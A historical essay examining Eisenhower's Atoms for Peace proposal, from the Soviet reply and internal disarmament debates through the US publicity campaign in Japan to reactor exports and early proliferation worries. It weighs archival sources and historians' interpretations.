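Eisenhower recorded his reasons in his diary two days after the speech. The European history archive CVCE has published the entry as *Excerpt from the diary of Dwight D. Eisenhower* (1953). Two of the purposes he gave in his diary and letters that December were to reduce the Soviet supply of bomb material and to open a channel for talks.

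These two purposes were in tension. Equal deposits would have taken a larger share of the smaller Soviet stockpile, as Soviet planners could work out. Larger deposits would therefore have benefited the United States more while giving the Soviet Union less reason to take part. Opening a channel only required the two governments to run something together, and a small bank with token deposits would have been enough. Eisenhower stressed in the speech that the first contributions would be small, which suggests that he put the channel first and hoped for a drawdown later.

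A diary entry is good evidence of what Eisenhower believed he was doing, but it can't show how much he would have given up to get an agreement. His officials soon had to discuss that question when the Soviets replied.

### The Soviet reply

The Soviet government answered on 21 December. It agreed to talks but objected that the bank would take only a small part of the world's atomic material and leave the rest available for weapons. It proposed that governments first promise unconditionally never to use atomic or hydrogen weapons.

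The objection was sound, since Eisenhower had offered no limit on production. But a promise not to use the bomb would not have eliminated any warheads. It would also have hurt the United States more than the Soviet Union, because the New Look relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation. The Soviet position was not new, either. According to a declassified American paper in the online archive of the human rights group ICAAD, the Soviet Union had again called for an unconditional ban in September without saying how to enforce it. Gromyko had asked for much the same in 1946.

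On 28 December, three weeks after the speech, the State and Defense Department officials who had to carry it out met in Washington to plan a response and quarrelled over what Eisenhower had offered. Jackson described the argument to Eisenhower the next day in *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*. Robert Bowie of the State Department believed that the speech had committed the United States to discussing atomic disarmament separately, without waiting for an agreement on conventional forces. Frank Nash of the Defense Department called that "defense suicide". The Soviet Union had the larger army, and the Pentagon was reorganising American defence around atomic weapons.

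Jackson settled the argument for the time being by taking the narrowest view of the proposal. He told the meeting that Eisenhower had only proposed to start pooling some material, however little, for peaceful purposes, and that Soviet participation might lead to further agreements. He added that Eisenhower had never meant "to interfere with the planned build-up" of American atomic forces. Jackson had written most of the drafts, so his statement is useful evidence of what the proposal was meant to do. He thought the United States could make the offer sincerely while building weapons as planned.

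Jackson also told Eisenhower not to worry about how clever the Soviet reply was. He wrote that the drafters had predicted it weeks or even months earlier, and that the Soviet leaders could hardly have answered differently without admitting that they were "hopelessly trapped". One would expect this if the speech was a propaganda manoeuvre. But experienced negotiators also try to predict the other side's answer, and in the same memo Jackson wanted the American ambassador in Moscow to resume his conversations with the Soviet foreign minister and "get down to cases".

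The administration had prepared much more thoroughly for the world's reaction to the speech than for a Soviet acceptance. In the last week of December, a working group from the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission was still sorting out practical details that American negotiators would need if the Soviet Union agreed to discuss the bank. By then, Jackson's office had been working on the speech for six months.

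### Had the administration ruled out disarmament?

Chernus writes that the search for candour had nothing to do with arms control, and that the administration had decided against any serious disarmament initiatives. He bases this on the instructions that American delegates to the UN Disarmament Commission received in May 1953, and on a message from Dulles to Lodge in early June.

Both documents predate the fuel bank proposal, and the instructions covered only May to September. They also fit the advice of the Oppenheimer panel, whose members considered the UN talks hopeless and misleading. A government could follow that advice because it had no interest in disarmament or because it wanted to pursue it elsewhere. The documents are strong evidence about the spring and early summer, but they don't establish what Eisenhower wanted in December.

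The fuel bank, as Eisenhower presented it, fits Chernus's finding fairly well. He did not ask for cuts in weapons or limits on production, and according to Jackson he never meant to slow the buildup. But some of the evidence from the autumn and winter does not fit. With Eisenhower's approval, Strauss worked on a plan that would have closed uranium mines and plutonium reactors. In late December, in the State Department's *Atomic Control Plan*, Bowie sketched a system to control the production, storage and use of atomic material. Eisenhower later became the first president to propose a worldwide end to producing fissile material for weapons, according to Burr (2010) of the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

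The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Questions Nuclear Disarmament and Orders Further Study of America's Atomic Strategy* summarises Eisenhower's 31 December reply to Jackson. Eisenhower was happy for Jackson to go ahead with his publicity ideas if Dulles and Strauss agreed, but he had reservations about Jackson's argument on disarmament. He thought total disarmament was largely unrealistic because the Soviet Union would never accept the very strict inspection it would need. He was less sure about getting rid of atomic weapons alone. The United States had more of them, but he did not think this should decide the matter, since such weapons might favour whichever country was willing to launch a surprise attack. He asked to meet Jackson, Dulles, Wilson and Strauss to think it through.

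Jackson had told the officials on 28 December that Eisenhower never intended to pursue atomic disarmament on its own. Three days later Eisenhower was treating it as an open question. Most likely, the administration had no disarmament plan it was ready to negotiate in December 1953, and the president had not yet decided whether he wanted one. This was less cynical than ruling out disarmament, but it still left the Soviet Union with little to accept except the bank.

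### What officials meant by psychological warfare

American officials in the 1950s used "psychological warfare" for any word or deed planned for its effect on opinion, including true statements and real policies, though today the phrase suggests lies and manipulation. So proof that Jackson's office treated Atoms for Peace as psychological warfare does not settle whether officials were sincere about the offer.

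Jackson's list of ideas for answering the Soviet reply shows how broad the term "psychological warfare" was. He wanted a television talk by Strauss or Dulles, a supportive speech by a foreign diplomat, and a leak about the working group. On 24 December the US Information Agency had already ordered its posts abroad to begin a campaign about atomic energy in daily life (USIA, *President's UN Speech*, 1953). But Jackson also suggested that the American and West German governments and private companies pay for a nuclear power plant in Berlin, which would have given the city electricity even if the Soviet Union blockaded it again. He expected the effect on opinion to be "absolutely electrifying", and added that the United States would be "matching words with action".

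Nobody built the plant, but it would have been both real aid and excellent propaganda. The fuel bank could also serve both purposes. Strauss had required from the start that the United States should benefit whether or not the Soviet Union agreed. Soviet acceptance would give Eisenhower his channel for talks and perhaps reduce Soviet stocks, while a refusal would show neutral countries that the Soviet Union had turned down electricity and medicine. Officials could sincerely hope for acceptance while preparing to benefit from a refusal, and different officials probably hoped for different things.

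The two groups of historians disagree about how much Eisenhower was willing to give up for an agreement, and the critics have the stronger case on this point. The plan that would have restrained American production disappeared during the drafting, and Jackson assured worried officials that the buildup was not at risk. The defenders are more convincing about the talks, which Eisenhower seems to have wanted, and about the 31 December memo, in which he was willing to question his own strategy.

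Eisenhower saw no contradiction between arming and negotiating. In January 1954 he told Congress that the United States would be in a better position to talk to the Soviet Union if it maintained its military strength and drew closer to its allies. In a passage the Federation of American Scientists reprinted in its newsletter that month, he said he had made his atomic proposals to the United Nations "in this spirit".

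## How the publicity campaign worked, with Japan as the main case

American officials began publicising Atoms for Peace as soon as Eisenhower gave the speech, and within a year they were sending radio programmes, films, books and travelling exhibitions around the world. The US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American publicity abroad, produced most of the material. The Operations Coordinating Board planned the campaign and tried to coordinate it with the government's other activities, including bomb tests. Japan was probably the hardest place to persuade people that nuclear energy was a good thing. American officials also surveyed opinion there often enough to give some idea of what the publicity achieved.

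### Working through local people

USIA first publicised the speech in its usual way. On 24 December 1953, it ordered a campaign about atomic energy in daily life and told its posts that they now needed "subtler methods". It told them not to stress that the United States had made the proposal or would supply the material.

USIA sent its posts the names of scientists in local atomic research, people from 23 countries who had taken American courses on radioisotopes, and institutions that had received isotopes from the United States. (Radioisotopes are radioactive forms of elements, which doctors and biologists use as tracers and treatments.) A post could then place a newspaper feature about a local scientist, tie it to Eisenhower's proposal, and get the scientist onto the radio, "preferably under private auspices". If a country's isotopes had come from somewhere else, the post should publicise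 that too. USIA reminded its staff that Britain had supplied more isotopes to other countries than the United States had.

Playing down the American role could still improve America's reputation. Newspapers had already told their readers that the idea was American, and a local doctor describing a treatment would probably convince more people than an American official could.

USIA also wanted scientific meetings to pass resolutions supporting Eisenhower. A year later, the Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report on Nuclear Energy Projects and Related Information Programs* (1954) credited the agency's work with professional groups for three such resolutions, from the International Council of Women, an international congress of medical women and a British cooperative guild. These resolutions are poor evidence of independent support because officials had sought them. An attempt to set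 up prizes for peaceful nuclear work was less successful because the industry group willing to sponsor them had no money.

The Operations Coordinating Board titled its plan of 15 March 1954 "Program to exploit the A-Bank proposals of the President's UN speech". According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Operations Coordinating Board Develops a Strategy to Promote Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace*, a February draft presented the proposal as an opening for cooperation rather than an immediate answer to disarmament. The planners thought practical results would make foreigners more likely to believe the United States, so they suggested an international science school and a larger supply of isotopes.

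### The output of 1954

The Board's progress report covers 10 March to 15 October 1954, with some plans for the following months.

| Medium | What the Board reported |
|---|---|
| Radio | The Voice of America gave the subject more consistent attention than any other |
| Press | 91 news items sent to posts since 1 July for use in foreign newspapers |
| Film | Three 20-minute films in production; newsreel footage shown to audiences in 34 countries |
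| Exhibitions | Three open, in Brazil, Germany and Italy, with the Italian one touring 18 cities; three more in preparation for Belgium, South Asia and the Middle East |
| Display panels | Sets of 27 large colour panels for all USIA information centres |
| Books | 15 foreign-language editions of Gordon Dean's *Report on the Atom* in preparation, with the Burmese one already out |

The 91 news items averaged about six a week. USIA supplied the newsreel footage "on an unattributed basis", so audiences could watch it without knowing that it came from the American government. The footage itself showed real uses of nuclear energy in the United States.

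These figures count what officials sent out. The Board said much less about how people responded. It reported "a large measure of world interest" and quoted the British weekly *The Economist*, which had apparently called the proposal "genuine psychological warfare". The Board included this remark in its appraisal of the campaign's effectiveness, so it evidently regarded it as praise.

### The same officials handled bomb tests

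The Board gave the campaign to a working group from the State and Defense Departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, USIA, the civil defence agency and others. The group also advised on how and when to announce news about weapons. Between May and October 1954 it dealt with statements on a series of hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific, a national civil defence exercise, fallout over the United States, and preparations for more tests in Nevada. It was told to consider how each announcement fitted with the government's other upcoming actions.

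In its secret report, the Operations Coordinating Board said Atoms for Peace was useful on the radio both as a positive theme and "as a counterbalance to negative reactions abroad", such as protests against American bomb tests. The Board expected the next tests to cause trouble with foreign opinion, especially in the Far East, and offered the working group's help in limiting it. It also warned that telling the public a great deal about fallout could, in some circumstances, harm international security interests.

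The group's meeting on 6 December 1954 shows how close the two jobs were. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Memorandum of Meeting* (1954) records that members first went over a presidential statement for the anniversary of the UN speech, then turned to fallout. An official described the problems of preparing a factual and unsensational account of it. The group recommended that the civil defence agency remove the words "deadly dust" from every version of the film *A New Look at the H-bomb*. The phrase was lurid but not false, since fallout could kill people.

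The Atoms for Peace speech came almost three months before the test that caused most of the protests, so the government did not invent the program to cover up these tests. But by the autumn of 1954 officials were deliberately using good news about reactors to offset bad news about bombs.

### Hopes that reactors could not yet meet

USIA's instruction of December 1953 forbade its posts to promise particular benefits to particular countries, because the promises might lead to damaging disappointments. A year later people were expecting too much anyway. The Board found that people in less industrial countries tended to see the American programme as a cure for their basic economic problems. Their opinion leaders looked forward to complete nuclear power systems and were less interested in the research and training that had to come first. In advanced countries, many people were waiting to see what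 the United States would actually supply.

The Board concluded that world hopes for nuclear power were higher than the technology and its cost justified. It wanted USIA to explain the technical difficulties, in case people accused the United States of "deliberately withholding a boon to mankind". It also asked policymakers to consider foreign interest when deciding how fast to develop nuclear power.

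Officials sharpened this warning as they revised the report. The Operations Coordinating Board's *Progress Report of the OCB on Nuclear Energy Projects* (1954), a draft from 1 November, already called the hopes excessive. In the final version, officials added that the government had to balance further publicity for nuclear power against its "ability to make good on its propaganda promises".

The publicity had therefore begun to put pressure on policy. USIA could produce a film about atomic power stations in a few months, but engineers needed years to build a station. Until they did, every successful exhibition increased the number of people who might later feel cheated. The government had more to offer in research reactors and training, but these were not what many people were hoping for.

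### The Lucky Dragon and the petitions

On 1 March 1954, radioactive ash from an American hydrogen bomb test code-named Bravo fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Daigo Fukuryu Maru*, or *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. The boat was about 85 miles from Bikini Atoll, outside the United States' declared danger zone. The newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* broke the story on 16 March, after the boat came home. People panicked when they learned that shops had sold radioactive tuna, and Bruno, in *L'exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l'énergie atomique (1955-1957)*, describes factories that could not make Geiger counters fast enough to meet demand.

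In May, residents of Tokyo's Suginami district started a petition against hydrogen bombs. That same month, Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers, and warmongers". One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September, and soon afterwards the movement had 14 million signatures. It eventually collected 32 million, from about a third of the population, according to *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the "Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power"* (Tanaka and Kuznick, 2011).

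The head of the American information service in Tokyo later recalled that the incident had turned the Japanese against Atoms for Peace, but other officials thought they needed more of the program. On 23 March, a week after the story broke, an adviser named E. G. Erskine urged the Operations Coordinating Board to mount "a vigorous offensive on the non-war uses of atomic energy" and to build reactors in Japan and Berlin. In the memo, quoted in *The Coming of a Second Sun* (Zwigenberg, 2012), Erskine argued that this would counter Soviet propaganda and limit the harm already done in Japan. A month later the Board had a list of measures to offset Japanese hostility to the hydrogen bomb, including finding out whether people would be interested in a large permanent exhibition on peaceful uses of atomic energy.

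In Japan, then, the American campaign was largely a response to the protests against weapons.

### Shoriki and the Tokyo exhibition

The Americans needed a Japanese partner and found one in Matsutaro Shoriki, who owned the *Yomiuri* and Japan's first commercial television network. Shoriki, a strong anti-communist, had spent two years in prison after the war as a suspected war criminal before being released without trial. He became the minister responsible for atomic energy in November 1955, so he was promoting nuclear power as both a publisher and a politician.

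Shoriki's assistant, Hidetoshi Shibata, worked with an American named Daniel Watson, who claimed to represent the White House. Shibata wrote in his memoirs that he told Watson about a Japanese saying on using poison to control poison, and suggested they use the good side of nuclear power to break the movement against nuclear weapons. Zwigenberg notes that another historian doubts the meeting was this dramatic but accepts that Watson took part in the campaign.

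The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was also involved. Its officers in Japan, who used the code name PODAM for Shoriki, wrote about their work with him in a memo of 18 November 1955, *PODAM/Japanese Public Opinion Regarding Atomic Energy*. They said that one of them had cultivated him for about a year, persuaded him to impose a consistent anti-communist line on his newspaper and television network, and then interested him in atomic energy. They had also helped arrange a visit in May by John Jay Hopkins, the president of the arms manufacturer General Dynamics, and two American scientists, and had stepped in several times when Shoriki and the exhibition's American sponsors quarrelled.

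The exhibition opened in Tokyo's Hibiya Park on 1 November 1955 with a Shinto purification ceremony and a message from Eisenhower. Visitors saw a full-size model of a research reactor and could try the "magic hands", mechanical arms for handling radioactive material from a distance. The organisers covered electricity, medicine, farming and food preservation but carefully left out weapons.

The *Yomiuri* had organised its own nuclear exhibition in August 1954, apparently without American sponsors. It displayed photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and fishing gear from the *Lucky Dragon* alongside material on nuclear electricity. The organisers of the 1955 exhibition left out the weapons, which made it easier for visitors to look at reactors without thinking about bombs.

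USIA (1955) reported from Tokyo that about 350,000 people had visited the exhibition in six weeks, although the *Yomiuri* claimed 370,000. Students made up 45% of visitors, office workers 33% and industrial workers only 6%. About 60% of visitors bought a brochure that the American information service had designed, and the sales helped the newspaper reduce its losses as co-sponsor. Those losses make Shibata's later claim that the United States had paid for everything hard to believe.

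Exhibitions on the same theme then toured ten more places until August 1957, each sponsored by at least one local newspaper. Zwigenberg puts the total attendance at more than 2.5 million, or about one visitor for every thirteen signatures on the petition.

*Largest psychological operation in history* (2011), an article by the left-wing news service Japan Press Weekly, cites a USIA report that the United States gave Japanese radio stations 18,000 hours of programmes on atomic subjects in the year to September 1955. A year has only 8,760 hours, so the agency must have added up hours across many stations. The figure doesn't measure how many people listened.

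### Hiroshima

In September or October 1954 Thomas Murray of the Atomic Energy Commission suggested that the United States build a nuclear power station in Japan as "a dramatic and Christian gesture". In January 1955 Congressman Sidney Yates proposed putting one in Hiroshima. The mayor, Shinzo Hamai, said it would comfort the souls of the dead. The local branch of the movement against nuclear weapons objected, mainly because the plant might serve military purposes or become a target in a war. The Eisenhower administration did not support the plan, and the plant was never built.

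USIA had also considered opening its exhibition in Hiroshima but decided against it, because people might connect the exhibits with the bomb. It changed its mind after the success in Tokyo. Abol Fazl Fotouhi, the popular head of the American cultural centre in Hiroshima, recruited the city, the prefecture, the university and the main local newspaper as sponsors.

Early in 1956, the city of Hiroshima removed more than 2,000 objects from the atomic bomb museum to make room for the Atoms for Peace exhibition. The museum's director opposed the removal. Some survivors called the objects relics, and others asked why the city had money for an exhibition but not for the care of bomb victims. At a public meeting in March, a Hiroshima University professor asked whether the museum was a shrine. Fotouhi wrote that the survivors' organisations withdrew their objections after this exchange, but Zwigenberg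 considers his account only partly true.

The exhibition opened on 27 May and drew about 110,000 people in three weeks, many of them on school trips. The Japanese word for atomic bomb never appeared in its brochure. Several prominent visitors noticed other omissions. Ichiro Moritaki, a philosopher and a leader of the survivors, asked what would happen to the waste and what the operators would do if a reactor failed. But a local shopkeeper who had lost his parents and children to the bomb was so impressed that he offered a television set as a prize for the exhibition's millionth visitor in Japan. In August, Moritaki himself told the founding meeting of the national survivors' organisation that atomic power must become a servant of human happiness, a statement he later regretted.

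Zwigenberg sees the contrast between the 1955 row over the reactor and the 1956 welcome for the exhibition as good evidence that opponents had changed their minds. It is some evidence, but people could enjoy a three-week exhibition and still not want a reactor, and many leading citizens had wanted the reactor in 1955. The Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2* reports that some survivors supported nuclear energy because they wanted to find meaning in the deaths of people they loved. The national survivors' organisation was also seeking compensation and could not risk offending the conservative politicians who backed nuclear power.

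The city kept some of the American exhibits in the museum, over the director's protests, and removed them in 1967.

### What the polls measured

USIA surveyed visitors in Tokyo before and after they saw the exhibition. Its telegram paraphrases the four questions and gives the percentage of favourable answers. The last column gives each gain as a share of the people who did not give the favourable answer before the exhibition. This calculation assumes that the visitors in the two surveys were otherwise alike.

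| View | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain as a share of those not yet convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected to benefit personally from atomic energy in their lifetime | about 76 | 87 | 46% |
| Wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76 | 85 | 38% |
| Believed the US had made the greatest strides in peaceful uses | 57 | 71 | 33% |
| Were convinced the US was sincerely interested in sharing atomic know-how | 41 | 53 | 20% |

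USIA called the results, along with attendance and press coverage, "conclusive evidence" of success. The exhibition probably changed what visitors said as they left. The telegram gives no sample size, but a survey at the 1956 Osaka exhibition, now in the Social Science Japan Data Archive's *Survey on the Use of Atomic Energy for Peaceful Purposes, 1956* (1998), covered two groups of 250 people. If the Tokyo groups were that large, chance alone would rarely produce changes of this size.

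The visitors had chosen to come, though, and three-quarters of them already favoured atomic research. USIA sponsored the exhibition and questioned them there, so some may have answered out of politeness. Nobody seems to have questioned them again a month later. The exhibition did worst on the question about American sincerity. Before going in, fewer than half of these mostly educated visitors believed that the United States really wanted to share its knowledge, and 47% were still not convinced after at least an hour and a half of American exhibits.

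Officials described the result in more general terms as it moved up through the government. Japan Press Weekly quotes an August 1956 Operations Coordinating Board report describing "a public opinion poll taken before and after the Tokyo exhibit", with a favourable change "directly attributed to the exhibit". This was probably the Tokyo visitor survey, but a reader in Washington could easily have taken it for a poll of the Japanese public.

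Polls of the wider population were less encouraging. In an April 1956 survey by the American information service, which Tanaka and Kuznick cite, 60% of Japanese thought nuclear energy would be "more of a curse than a boon to mankind", and only 25% believed that the United States was "making sincere efforts" at nuclear disarmament.

According to the media scholar Mitsuo Ikawa, the Japanese were more likely than Europeans to choose "curse". His 2014 review of research on nuclear power and public opinion, *「原子力と世論」研究・再考*, adds that Japanese newspapers rarely asked about peaceful uses in their own polls. The American surveys are therefore among the few that exist, and they were commissioned by the same government that ran the campaign.

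In a separate project, Ikawa found that Japanese respondents in the 1950s expected to benefit from atomic energy in their lifetimes but thought it would do humanity more harm than good. American officials considered this contradictory and called it atomic hysteria. But someone could reasonably expect cheaper electricity and also fear a nuclear war. "Nuclear energy" could mean reactors or bombs, so asking whether it was a curse or a boon cannot show what people thought of reactors alone.

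The most impressive figures in favour of the campaign come from a classified report on American propaganda. According to Tanaka and Kuznick, 70% of Japanese associated the word "atom" with "harmful" in 1956, but only 30% did in 1958. They credit the drop to increased American publicity. Even if the figures are right, the drop may have had other causes. Japan started its first reactor in August 1957, and Japanese newspapers and politicians were promoting nuclear power themselves. Without a similar group who had missed the campaign, it is impossible to say how much of the drop it caused. The question behind the figures also did not mention the United States.

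### Did the campaign create Japanese support for nuclear power?

In a memo, CIA officers credited Shoriki with reversing Japan's attitude, but claimed much of the credit for their own side. According to the memo, a news agency wanted to praise the exhibition's American sponsors for the change, and the sponsors' chief passed the credit on to Shoriki. Shoriki told Eisenhower that visitors had "lost all their bitter memories of the past", in a letter that CIA staff translated and typed for him to sign. All of these people had reasons to exaggerate, and the exhibition had been open for less than three weeks.

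Their account also leaves out what Japanese newspapers had been printing for years. Takekawa (2012), *Drawing A Line Between Peaceful and Military Uses of Nuclear Power*, examined the three largest papers from 1945 to 1955 and found support for peaceful nuclear energy from the beginning. On 16 August 1945, the day after Japan announced its surrender, the *Asahi* reported that atomic power might replace coal and oil. The *Mainichi* looked forward to a second industrial revolution in 1947. On New Year's Day 1953, eleven months before Eisenhower's speech, the *Yomiuri* published a discussion among scientists under the headline "Hydrogen Bombs to Be Used for Peace".

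The *Asahi* and the *Mainichi* each sold nearly twice as many copies a day as the *Yomiuri*, so Shoriki's paper cannot explain a consensus that included all three. The timing of Japan's first reactor budget also suggests that the American campaign was not its main cause. Yasuhiro Nakasone and other conservative politicians got the budget through the lower house on 4 March 1954, before the *Lucky Dragon* had returned and long before the exhibition. Nakasone was responding partly to Eisenhower's speech, but he had already visited American nuclear laboratories in 1953.

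American influence played some part in the early support, however. The *Asahi* quoted President Truman's optimistic speeches about the atom and praised his offer of medical isotopes in 1947. Until October 1949 the occupation authorities also censored reporting on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so newspapers described the promise of atomic energy to readers who had seen little of what radiation did to people. Takekawa's evidence comes from the press, and he leaves open when the wider public came to agree. The "curse" poll suggests many people were slower to accept nuclear energy than their newspapers were.

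The campaign probably sped up a change that was already under way. It gave supporters in Japan money, equipment and crowds, and made doubts about waste and accidents easier to ignore. Even the opposition offered little resistance. Inejiro Asanuma, a Socialist leader, declared his support for atomic energy at the Tokyo preview, according to an unevaluated report in the CIA's *Atoms for Peace Show/Political Observations/Hiroshima Maidens/Emergence of Matsutaro Shoriki* (1955).

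Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons did not ease. In February 1956, two months after the Tokyo exhibition closed, both sides of the Diet, Japan's parliament, backed a resolution calling for an end to all nuclear tests. According to an American embassy cable in the ICAAD archive, the resolution named the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Ikawa found that hostility to American tests was strongest among university graduates and people of higher political and economic standing. The Tokyo exhibition had drawn mainly students and office workers, so its visitors may have been much the same sort of people.

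The *Yomiuri* also continued to publish concerns about weapons. During its exhibition, it ran a column complaining that other newspapers had nearly ignored radioactive rain in Niigata, which would have been front-page news a year earlier. The columnist wrote that the rain seemed to fall only when leaders wanted to stress the horror of the bomb, and to stop when they wanted to promote peaceful uses. This suggests that enthusiasm for reactors was distracting some editors from fallout, and that people could see it happening.

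Japanese readers could want the technology and still distrust the country offering it. The *Mainichi* had supported peaceful uses of atomic energy since 1946, yet it attacked the American campaign as "shrewd commercialism in the guise of 'atoms for peace'". The polls are consistent with this mix of interest and distrust, although their questions and respondents differed. The campaign seems to have had some success in presenting the United States as advanced, less in presenting it as generous, and very little in persuading people that the country was restraining its own weapons.

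Some American officials hoped that accepting reactors would eventually lead people to accept bombs. Gerard Smith of the State Department had chaired the working group that wanted "deadly dust" out of the film. In December 1956 he replied to a Defense Department official who had asked how to reduce the political obstacles to storing nuclear weapons in Japan. In the letter, quoted by Japan Press Weekly, Smith advised concentrating on peaceful uses for the time being, after which Japan might "accept and perhaps eventually want the availability of atomic weapons". The letter fits Kuznick's charge about the nuclear taboo much more closely than anything from 1953, but Smith wrote it a year after the Tokyo exhibition, so it can't prove why officials organised the exhibition.

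If that was the plan, the Japanese public did not go along with it. *"Nuclear Allergy" In Japan Abating*, a newspaper report from August 1969, describes a country that still regarded atomic war with "an unparalleled dread", even though political quarrels had badly weakened its protest movement.

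## How reactors, fuel and training reached other countries

When Eisenhower gave his speech, American law in effect banned American companies from exporting reactors. In 1955, visitors to the exhibition in Tokyo saw a full-size model of a research reactor. By the middle of 1959, American companies had 17 research reactors running in other countries and were building 16 more.

### The law and the policy of August 1954

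The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the whole American nuclear programme secret and strictly controlled exports. Congress rewrote the Act in August 1954. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, American companies could then sell nuclear technology and material abroad if the receiving country promised not to use them to develop weapons. The two governments recorded the terms in a treaty-like contract called an agreement for cooperation.

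A government that received American nuclear help had to promise only that it would not use the American items to develop nuclear weapons. *Distillations* magazine's *Atoms for Peace* (2014) describes a broader pledge not to develop nuclear weapons at all. Britain had already tested an atomic bomb when its agreement took effect in July 1955, and France had an agreement while it was working on its first bomb. A country could keep its promise about an American reactor and still make bomb material in a reactor from somewhere else.

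The National Security Council settled what to offer in NSC 5431/1, a policy paper dated 13 August 1954. The Operations Coordinating Board listed its main courses of action: the United States would negotiate to set up the international agency, organise a scientific conference, help selected countries build research and medical reactors, and provide training and technical advice. Officials were also thinking about foreign opinion. On 9 August, CIA analysts had drafted a memorandum on the *Political and Psychological Effects of a US Program for Cooperation* (1954).

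U.S. officials first described their direct help to other countries as temporary. *Program to Develop Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy*, a report from December 1954, called the reactor school and technical assistance "interim programs" to run while governments negotiated over the International Atomic Energy Agency. Five years later the agency existed, but the United States was still supplying most countries directly and expected no major change soon. Some officials had begun to worry that these direct deals were undercutting the agency.

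### From signature to working reactor

A country first signed an agreement for cooperation. According to a 1959 progress report by the Atomic Energy Commission and the State Department, contained in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, at least 18 agreements took effect between 10 June and 11 August 1955, starting with Turkey's. Most covered only research. Agreements that also covered power reactors came more slowly, partly because much of the technology was secret until the end of 1956.

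The country then chose a reactor. The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) counted about a dozen American companies offering reactors for export and eight more offering design or construction services. By February 1957, 12 countries had ordered 16 research reactors from six American manufacturers.

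The US government helped pay for reactors in other countries with grants of $350,000. A grant would cover nearly half the expected $750,000 cost of South Vietnam's project, but less than 4% of the $10 million expected for Belgium's. The grants therefore made the most difference to countries planning small reactors, many of which could not easily have afforded one without help.

The United States leased enriched uranium for research reactors and so kept ownership of it. In November 1956 Eisenhower also approved terms for supplying power reactors, including commitments to supply fuel for roughly a reactor's operating life. The price of uranium enriched to 20% fell to about $16 a gram, from $25 the year before. The Atomic Energy Commission offered to buy the plutonium that formed in the fuel at $12 a gram and promised to use it only for peaceful purposes. The offer lowered the cost of generating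 electricity and gave reactor owners a reason to return used fuel, which helped the United States control the plutonium.

The 20% limit on enrichment had exceptions for gram-sized research samples and for materials testing reactors, which expose metals and fuels to intense radiation to see how they hold up. By 1959, negotiations between two governments were typically about amending an existing research agreement to allow more uranium and higher enrichment. Researchers wanted more highly enriched fuel because it lets engineers build a compact reactor that produces more neutrons for experiments, but such fuel is also closer to the material needed for a bomb.

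Finally, countries needed trained people to run the reactors. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, opened a reactor school for foreign students in March 1955, and laboratories at Oak Ridge taught students to handle radioisotopes. A centre in Puerto Rico taught Latin American students in Spanish. By 1959 foreigners could attend ten courses or training arrangements in subjects such as reactor operation, reactor hazards and uranium geology, though none had reprocessing in its title. The Commission also placed foreign scientists in its own laboratories, where they learned by working beside Americans.

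The 1959 progress report gives these totals for the programme up to 30 June of that year.

| Part of the programme | Total |
|---|---|
| Agreements for cooperation in effect | 43, with 41 countries and West Berlin |
| Agreements covering power as well as research, or power alone | 13 |
| American research reactors abroad | 17 running, 16 under construction |
| Research reactor grants | 19 |
| Contracts or letters of intent for power reactors | 5 |
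| Uranium-235 sent abroad | 286 kilograms |
| Foreigners trained on courses | 1,021 |
| Foreigners given individual training since 1956 | more than 800 |

By then, the United States had shipped only 0.6% of the 50,000 kilograms of uranium that Eisenhower had allocated for use abroad. It was exporting skills much faster than fuel, and it could not ask for skills back as it could with fuel.

### The Geneva conference

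The United Nations scientific conference opened in Geneva on 8 August 1955. Isidor Rabi, a physicist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, had drafted the plan, which Commission and State Department officials discussed the previous summer (Atomic Energy Commission, *Proposed Scientific Conference*, 1954). An advisory committee of seven countries, including India and the Soviet Union, had prepared the conference. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later recorded that 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and that 1,428 participants came.

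The United States released many of its declassified nuclear documents at the conference. In their 1957 report, the State Department and the Commission called the conference the programme's greatest concrete achievement so far. It was also the part of the programme that Washington could least control afterwards, because anyone could read a published paper, while a government had to promise not to misuse a reactor.

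Harold Knapp, an analyst at the Commission, was studying what controls the United States would need when it sent fuel to power reactors abroad. In early October 1955 he showed a draft to Farley, a State Department official, who described it in the memo *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). Knapp had concluded that any reasonably industrialized country could now learn from "the open literature" how to build a plant to separate plutonium. He thought the main danger from Atoms for Peace was the spread of knowledge, power reactors and plutonium separation, more than the uranium the United States might send abroad.

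Knapp did not say which publications he meant. They may have included the Geneva papers, which were less than two months old, but the United States had also been declassifying nuclear reports since the previous year. Knapp, a Commission analyst, believed that one of the hardest parts of the plutonium route was no longer secret, and he named Israel, Argentina and the Netherlands among the countries that might one day be able to make weapons.

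### The Soviet warning

The Soviet Union had made a similar argument during the negotiations over the fuel bank. Dulles and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handled the early talks. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Department of State*, they agreed in Berlin in January 1954 to limit the discussions to their two governments for the time being. Molotov also gave Dulles a draft declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, much like the Soviet proposal of December.

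The Soviet Union rejected the bank in a note to the State Department on 27 April, and again publicly in a *Pravda* article on 29 May. The article, summarised in the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*, repeated the old complaint that the bank would hold too little material. According to Touran's notes on the Commission's official history, Soviet officials also had a newer objection, that generating more electricity from reactors would give countries more material available for weapons.

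This was technically correct, since power reactors also make plutonium, and it exposed a weakness in the speech. Eisenhower had proposed generating electricity as a way to take material out of weapons, but the power stations would make new material that a government could use for bombs.

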